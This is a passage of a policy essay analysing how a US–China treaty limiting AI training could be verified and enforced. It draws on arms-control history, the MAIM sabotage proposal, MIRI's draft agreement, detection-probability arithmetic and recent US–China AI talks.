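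The injured state's interests also matter. In 2018 Trump cited China's missiles along with Russia's violation as reasons to leave the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. China had never joined, so it was free to build missiles that the treaty denied the United States. That disadvantage made the American threat to leave more credible, but it also gave Washington less reason to keep seeking a settlement. Russia would have had to destroy a deployed weapon to save a treaty that neither government valued as much as it once had.

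Evidence also made a difference. American allies agreed that the radar was illegal, though they doubted it was part of a nationwide defence, and satellites could later confirm its demolition. The case against the 9M729 relied on intelligence about its test flights, much of which the United States kept secret for years. An undeclared AI cluster would fall between the two. Inspectors could count its chips and watch a state remove them, but they could not be sure nobody had kept a copy of a model trained there.

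Koch and colleagues conclude that agreements between two states are easier to enforce, because the radar was the only one of their four cases under a purely bilateral treaty and also the only success. The 9M729, which is not one of the four, is evidence against this. The INF Treaty was also mainly a bargain between Washington and Moscow, but it failed once third countries had the banned weapon.

An AI treaty between the United States and China would have the same weakness if another country could build dangerous AI outside it. While the two remain far ahead, each has most to fear from the other, so the threat of a renewed race should help deter both from cheating. It would deter China more, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and the United States would start the race with a large advantage. An American government confident of winning might see the treaty's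 collapse as a small penalty, or even welcome it.

### Why smaller states face harsher enforcement

Koch and colleagues also studied Iraq, North Korea and Germany after the First World War. They found that a threat of occupation or attack could be the most effective inducement for states like these. The United States made no such threat over the radar or the missile.

International institutions also favour great powers. The UN Security Council is the final judge of violations of the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and any of its five permanent members can veto action against itself. Roberts thought in 2001 that other governments could act together against the worst offenders of the time, Iraq and North Korea, partly because neither was a major power.

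The loss L therefore takes different forms for different states. A smaller state can face trade sanctions, forced inspections and military strikes, although North Korea shows that such a state may withstand or avoid them. A great power mainly stands to lose its rival's restraint and the chance of further agreements. Those losses can be large, but they depend on how much the violator wants the relationship to continue, which other governments can't control.

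### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), describes a penalty that does not depend on the violator's goodwill. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Schmidt used to run Google; Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it achieve world dominance. If every great power expects this, none should try to gain dominance this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

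The sabotage would escalate, starting with spying on the project and then secret interference through insiders or hackers. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the computers, cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data center or threaten other targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think burying a data center would offer limited protection, because construction would take much longer and cost much more, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

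By Iklé's standard, sabotage alone is a restorative measure, because it removes the violator's gain without imposing any further loss. If an attack on a discovered project succeeds with probability s, cheating is worthwhile while p × s is below (G − C) / G, which is 96% in the invented example. Even sabotage that always worked would therefore not deter a three-year project that others had a 66% chance of finding. Sabotage might still stop the project, but to deter it the attacker would have to threaten a further loss, as the last step does.

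It is hard to locate the target and to judge how far a project has advanced, as AI Frontiers pointed out. A rival that waits for clear evidence may act too late, while one that acts on suspicion may attack a harmless data center. The MAIM proposal relies on espionage and also calls for states to make their projects more transparent, with AI systems helping to carry out inspections. This is a reasonable answer for the largest clusters, which are hard to hide and employ many people, but a much weaker one for a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, which searchers might never find.

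Critics also worry about escalation. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, dispute the comparison with mutual assured destruction. Under that doctrine a nuclear power strikes only after an attack, but under MAIM it would have to strike a rival that had not attacked anyone and could respond with nuclear weapons. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that bombing would probably be unnecessary because quieter sabotage is available. It also recommends that governments agree on what each step of escalation means and keep data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

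A rival is more likely to believe a threat of attack when the attacker has more at stake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping a project whose success would cost the attacker $500 billion, and that a war would cost it $10 trillion. The attack is worth $250 billion, so it makes sense only if the chance of starting a war is below 2.5%. If the project's success would cost the attacker $5 trillion, the acceptable chance of war rises to 25%. This is why MAIM is more believable against an imminent bid for superintelligence than against a modest breach of a compute threshold.

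Sabotage might also only delay the project, because a great power could restart it on other chips and would have learned where its defences were weak. The attacker would then have to find the project again.

Hendrycks has continued to defend MAIM, arguing with Adam Khoja in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that it is better than the alternatives. It may be, especially where no treaty exists. But a state that sabotages a treaty partner's suspected cluster may also destroy the treaty, particularly if the suspicion is wrong, as it apparently was over North Korea's underground complex in 1998.

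## The MIRI draft agreement and rules for a violator who can pay

The United States and China could each afford a hidden cluster, and other governments would struggle to punish either of them for building one. A treaty that binds them therefore has to rely on something other than expense. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The draft's fifteen articles would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI systems.

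### Limits that almost any government could afford to break

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. The ceiling for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23, because developers have publicly released many of them and nobody can recall the copies.

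Companies have already exceeded these limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24 by mid-2025. They set the limits low because nobody can tell in advance how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will let later models do more with the same computing power.

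The draft also gives each member 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, and large data centers can stay where they are. Members update their lists at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They also count broken chips as working until officials have overseen their destruction, so a member can't explain missing chips by saying they broke.

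With 16 chips, a run of 10^24 operations would take about two years even on favourable assumptions. The limit also makes possession itself a violation, so inspectors who found 500 chips in an undeclared warehouse wouldn't have to work out what the chips had computed. American officials had a harder task with the 9M729 missile, because each test flight could look legal on its own.

But low limits also make cheating cheap. At the chip speed used earlier for the satellite comparison, 1,000 H100-equivalents would perform more than 10^24 operations in about a month. They would cost about $50 million in the open, or $115 million if secrecy multiplied the price by 2.3. The higher figure is about 1% of Pakistan's annual military budget, so expense would not deter even a poor state from a breach of this size.

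### What each provision changes

The table relates the main provisions to the terms of the decision rule: cluster cost (C), detection probability (p), gain from cheating (G) and loss if caught (L). The last two columns are judgements based on the draft's wording and the historical cases.

| Provision | Effect | On the United States or China | On a smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Raise G, because rivals have stopped | Large gain for a cheat with many chips | Large gain, but only with enough chips |
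| Chips gathered into declared sites | Raises p | Weaker, because each government searches its own territory | Stronger, because foreign suppliers have sales records |
| Control of chip production | Raises C and limits G | Makes diversion harder, especially for China | Can cut off supply altogether |
| Monitoring of declared chips | Raises p | Weaker at military and intelligence sites | Stronger, with fewer sites to shield |
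| Research ban | Limits G and stops p from falling | Hard to check small teams | Hard to check small teams |
| Whistleblower protection | Raises p | Probably stronger in the United States than in China | Depends on how tightly the state controls its people |
| Challenge inspections | Raise p | Each power can block them | The state can't block them |
| Sanctions and surrender of chips | Raise L | Each power can probably block them | The state can't block them |
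| Sabotage and military strikes | Lower G and raise L | Could start a nuclear war | Much easier to threaten |
| Conditions for leaving | Raise L | Hard to enforce | Easier to enforce |

The controls on chip production would affect smaller states most. Inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling the machines that make them would need the consent of both the United States and China. The two powers could also cap yearly production so that no member could stockpile chips before leaving the agreement. For a state without its own factories, these rules could make a hidden cluster unobtainable at any price. They would also put Huawei's output under foreign monitoring, so China would lose a supply that other countries cannot easily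 count.

The Soviet case supports whistleblower protection more clearly than any other provision in the draft. Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect before he could safely describe Biopreparat. The draft would forbid retaliation against informants and their families, cancel any secrecy contract that stopped them from reporting, and oblige members to offer asylum and safe travel. At the leak rate estimated from the Soviet programme, about one in 70,000 per insider per year, a project with 500 insiders has a 2% chance of exposure over three years. If protection made people ten times as likely to talk (an invented figure), that chance would rise to 19%. Asylum, however, helps only those who can contact a foreign government or get out of the country. Scher and colleagues leave out cash rewards, which governments might see as paying their citizens to betray them.

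### The two powers can block inspections of themselves

Under the draft, any member can request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so each can block an inspection of its own territory. If the Council approves, the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected state also has a say in who the inspectors are.

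Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these inspections, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it, so an accused government cannot stop one alone. This rule may be less useful than it looks, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Still, a treaty intended to catch a great power would do better to start from the convention's rule, or at least to take away the accused state's vote.

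The Council can also order a violator to give up hardware and call for sanctions. The same consensus rule appears to cover these decisions, which would give the two powers a veto like that of the UN Security Council's permanent members. A smaller state has no veto and could face every penalty in the text.

The draft's remaining measure against a great power is what it calls Protective Actions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence may respond with sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes, without the Council's permission. It has to publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended, and other members promise not to treat the attack as aggression. This is close to the sabotage threat in "Superintelligence Strategy", except that the target has agreed to it beforehand. The agreement might slightly lower the risk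 of war, but a nuclear power under attack may not feel bound by a promise not to retaliate.

The draft makes its threat of force less believable by applying it to small breaches. It presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser need not prove intent. In mid-2025, though, such a run could have produced a model weaker than some that anyone could download, and it is hard to imagine the United States bombing China over that. The draft requires only that a response be necessary and proportionate. Penalties agreed in advance, ranging from modest for small breaches to severe for large ones, would be more believable.

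The draft's withdrawal rules are also meant to avoid the problem that ended the INF Treaty, whose violator may have wanted it to collapse. A state that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or destroy all its clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains open to attack if it resumes forbidden work. Other governments could probably enforce these rules on a state that imports its chips, but if the United States or China refused to comply, those governments would have to take the hardware by force.

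A great power might not need a hidden cluster, because members keep their chips. A government could expel the inspectors and start training in its declared data centers. A million H100-equivalents, a small part of what American companies own, could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Scher and colleagues mention several stronger safeguards that they left out of the agreement: switches that let each power permanently disable the other's clusters, chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries, and data centers in third countries, which could confiscate the chips. These would raise L for a great power more reliably than a threat of war, because the penalty would not depend on another government's willingness to fight. They would not affect chips that a state had never declared.

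### Could a state hide a network of tiny clusters?

The original draft banned states from splitting a training run among many sites connected over the internet, each with too few chips to need registration. But an inspector who found one site might not be able to show that it belonged to a network.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a limit on memory as well as computing speed. A cluster would have to be registered if its chips together had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. According to the simulations behind the proposal, the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret run at frontier scale and require five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because the simulations extrapolate from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

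For a great power, the number of sites matters much more than the doubled cost. If each site has a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing the network in a given year, a network of 4,000 sites has a 33% chance of exposure that year, and a network of 20,000 has an 86% chance.

MIRI expects three things to expose a network of this size. Members would already have found most existing chips, leaving few to hide. Tens of thousands of sites would need technicians, any of whom might report what they saw. And an inspection of one site might turn up evidence of the others. This argument is convincing when the violator is a company or a criminal group, which would have to hide from its own government as well as from foreign ones.

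The strongest objection is that a great power's own police and security services would help it hide the network. The government would be in charge of finding the chips on its territory, and Scher and colleagues concede that this process may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines it. The government could watch the technicians, as the KGB watched Soviet weapons scientists. It could also veto inspections. MIRI writes that the United States and China could carry out random inspections, but the draft allows inspections only on credible information and with the consent of both countries.

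A government with these powers might not bother with a network of sites. It could put a few thousand chips inside a single military base that already has guards and a large power supply, which would involve far fewer people. The argument that a hidden cluster would be exposed is therefore strongest for a network, which a great power has the least reason to choose.

Supply records partly address the objection. Scher and colleagues point out that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel. Nvidia's records could help China check what chips the American government has, and help the United States check China's imports. But Huawei's records are in China, where the government could alter them before an inspector arrived.

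### Finding a violation before it matters

Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, explained the standard of "effective verification" to the Senate during its 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty. If the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States had to be able to find out in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. American arms negotiators did not expect to catch every violation.

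The standard compares three lengths of time. Let D be the time other governments need to detect a violation, R the time they need to agree on a response and carry it out, and T the time the violator needs to gain something important. Verification is effective if

D + R < T.

The Krasnoyarsk radar met this standard because it was still unfinished when Gorbachev gave it up, but the 9M729 missile did not, because Russia deployed it years after American officials first became suspicious.

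For AI, T depends on the size of the hidden cluster and on how much training a dangerous system would require. An illustrative threshold for danger is 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's limit. The costs in the table are open prices, and the last column gives the draft's assessment of how hard each cluster size is to find.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Open cost | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 | How hard to find |
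|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5 million | 10 months | 80 years | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | $50 million | 1 month | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $500 million | 3 days | 10 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | $5 billion | 7 hours | 1 month | Easy |

Inspectors would almost certainly miss some training runs just above 10^24 FLOP, but under this assumption the misses would matter little. A cluster of 1,000 chips is hard to find, yet other governments would have eight years to find it. The gap between the legal limit and the dangerous level is a safety margin, which is the best argument for setting the limit low.

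The margin is thinnest for clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, the range that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out if a state actively hid them. A cluster of 10,000 would need about ten months. At the invented discovery rate of 15% a year, other governments would have a 12% chance of finding it in that time. To reach the 48% that deters the great power in the earlier example, they would need a yearly rate of about 55%.

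The draft sets deadlines to keep R short. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and inspectors must get access within a day of the Council's approval. If everyone cooperated, the process could take little more than a week. But great powers have taken years to settle such disputes, and the draft's deadlines don't force two governments to agree.

Better algorithms would shorten T. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, searchers who have to find clusters of 10,000 chips when the treaty begins would have to find clusters of about 1,100 after two years and 14 after six. By then, clusters too small to need registration would be dangerous. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and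 uses interviews and embedded auditors to check that researchers comply. This ban is probably the hardest provision to verify, since a small team with ordinary computers can do some of the research, but the rest of the treaty stops working without it.

Nitze's standard also fits AI less well than missiles. A few extra missiles hardly mattered when each side already had thousands of warheads, so negotiators could accept some cheating. If a single hidden project could produce superintelligence, missing one might defeat the treaty. Nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. If it is 10^25 instead of 10^26, all the times in the fourth column fall by a factor of ten, and a cluster of 1,000 chips would need only ten months.

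### Warning without a cap

In 2026 War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and foreign policy, published an article on a less ambitious bargain. The United States and China would each declare any training run above an agreed size before starting it, and let the other monitor it. Both would gain protection against surprise without having to stop training. They would also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

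A warning treaty gives a state less reason to cheat, because the state could do the same training legally and would gain only surprise by hiding it. Suppose the surprise is worth $100 billion to a great power, and the loss if caught is still $500 billion. The state could have built the same cluster openly, so hiding it costs only the extra $15 billion for secrecy in the first section's example. The break-even detection probability is then (100 − 15) / (100 + 500), or 14%, compared with 48% when the whole project was illegal. But governments may care less about a broken promise to give notice than about a secret bid for superintelligence. If the loss fell to $100 billion, the break-even probability would rise to 43%, and the warning treaty would lose most of its advantage.

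The article's main claim is that better monitoring can create new problems while solving old ones. To check that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. That information can also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. AI increases this risk because an analyst could use it to combine routine compliance records with satellite images and hiring data, and could re-examine the stored records years later with better tools. If inspectors collect less, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand further inspection.

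The United States and the Soviet Union failed to resolve a similar dispute in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban needed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. The article describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than technical findings.

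This argument is strongest for great powers, whose data centers may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. The article proposes designing monitoring so that inspectors receive only the answer they need and the inspected state can check what they have collected. Its author admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. The table's "stronger inspection" therefore involves a trade-off, because a great power that fears spying may prefer no treaty to one with a high detection probability.

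A warning treaty would be a poor substitute if MIRI is right about the danger, because every party could build superintelligence as long as it gave notice. It would also appeal more to a government that expected to fall behind than to one that expected to win. The article concedes that a leader who thinks a large lead could become permanent has little reason to join. That description fits the United States better than China at present. For governments unsure whether a lead would last, though, a warning treaty would require much less trust than a cap and would give both sides practice in monitoring before they tried one.

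### Equal rules and heavier inspection

The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country can affect states very unequally. If a smaller state has ten suspicious sites, inspectors could visit all of them twice. If China has 200 and one holds a hidden cluster, 20 visits chosen at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. A limit that rose with the size of a country's computing stock or its number of large industrial sites would treat states more equally.

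Holding every country to the same percentage of missing chips is also a poor standard, as the Plan A figures for the United States and China showed. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If they are right, inspectors should spend most of their effort in the two countries with the most chips to hide.

The draft subjects the United States and China to some extra scrutiny. Each runs its own verification effort and receives everything that the treaty's technical staff learn. But the draft also allows more limited physical access to sites that matter to national security, with more automated checks instead, and these two countries probably have the most such sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment could weaken the agreement if members thought it unfair.

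Smaller states could reasonably object that American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve their medium-sized training runs, and that the Council could order inspections of their territory without their vote. Giving them seats on the Council would make the rules fairer, but each new member would add another veto as long as decisions needed consensus. Letting a large majority approve an inspection over the accused state's objection would work better for catching a great power. However, the United States and China might refuse to sign on those terms, and a treaty without them would be pointless.

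States outside the agreement face the harshest rules. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines to make them, and could sell them other advanced chips only with authorisation. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. Non-members that tried to build superintelligence could also face sabotage and military strikes. Joining would let a state keep and use its chips, which gives most smaller states a strong reason to sign. This incentive works in advance, as Miller found the threat of sanctions did for nuclear weapons.

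Supply controls would work less well against a state that had stockpiled chips before refusing to join, and striking a nuclear-armed state would be dangerous. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would also be hard to include because China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

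### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about limits that inspectors could check. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

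In November, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting on 19 November, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

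Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their treaty that starts with steps much like these. The steps are a joint declaration on responsible use, then secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures of data center locations, and advance notice of large training runs. The advance notice would resemble the warning treaty. The United States and China have set up a channel and reached an unwritten understanding on military decisions, but they have not announced any exchange of data center locations or notice of training runs.

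Trump has also told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Xi's public position is more open to cooperation. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China gives up little by saying this while it is behind, and the statement does not commit it to admitting inspectors.

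Chips remain the main dispute between the United States and China. TechRadar reports that the United States still restricts sales of its best AI chips to China and has added controls on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. The MIRI draft would reverse much of this policy, because members could normally buy chips from one another once monitoring was in place. China would therefore have a strong reason to sign, but the United States would give up an advantage it is still trying to protect. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
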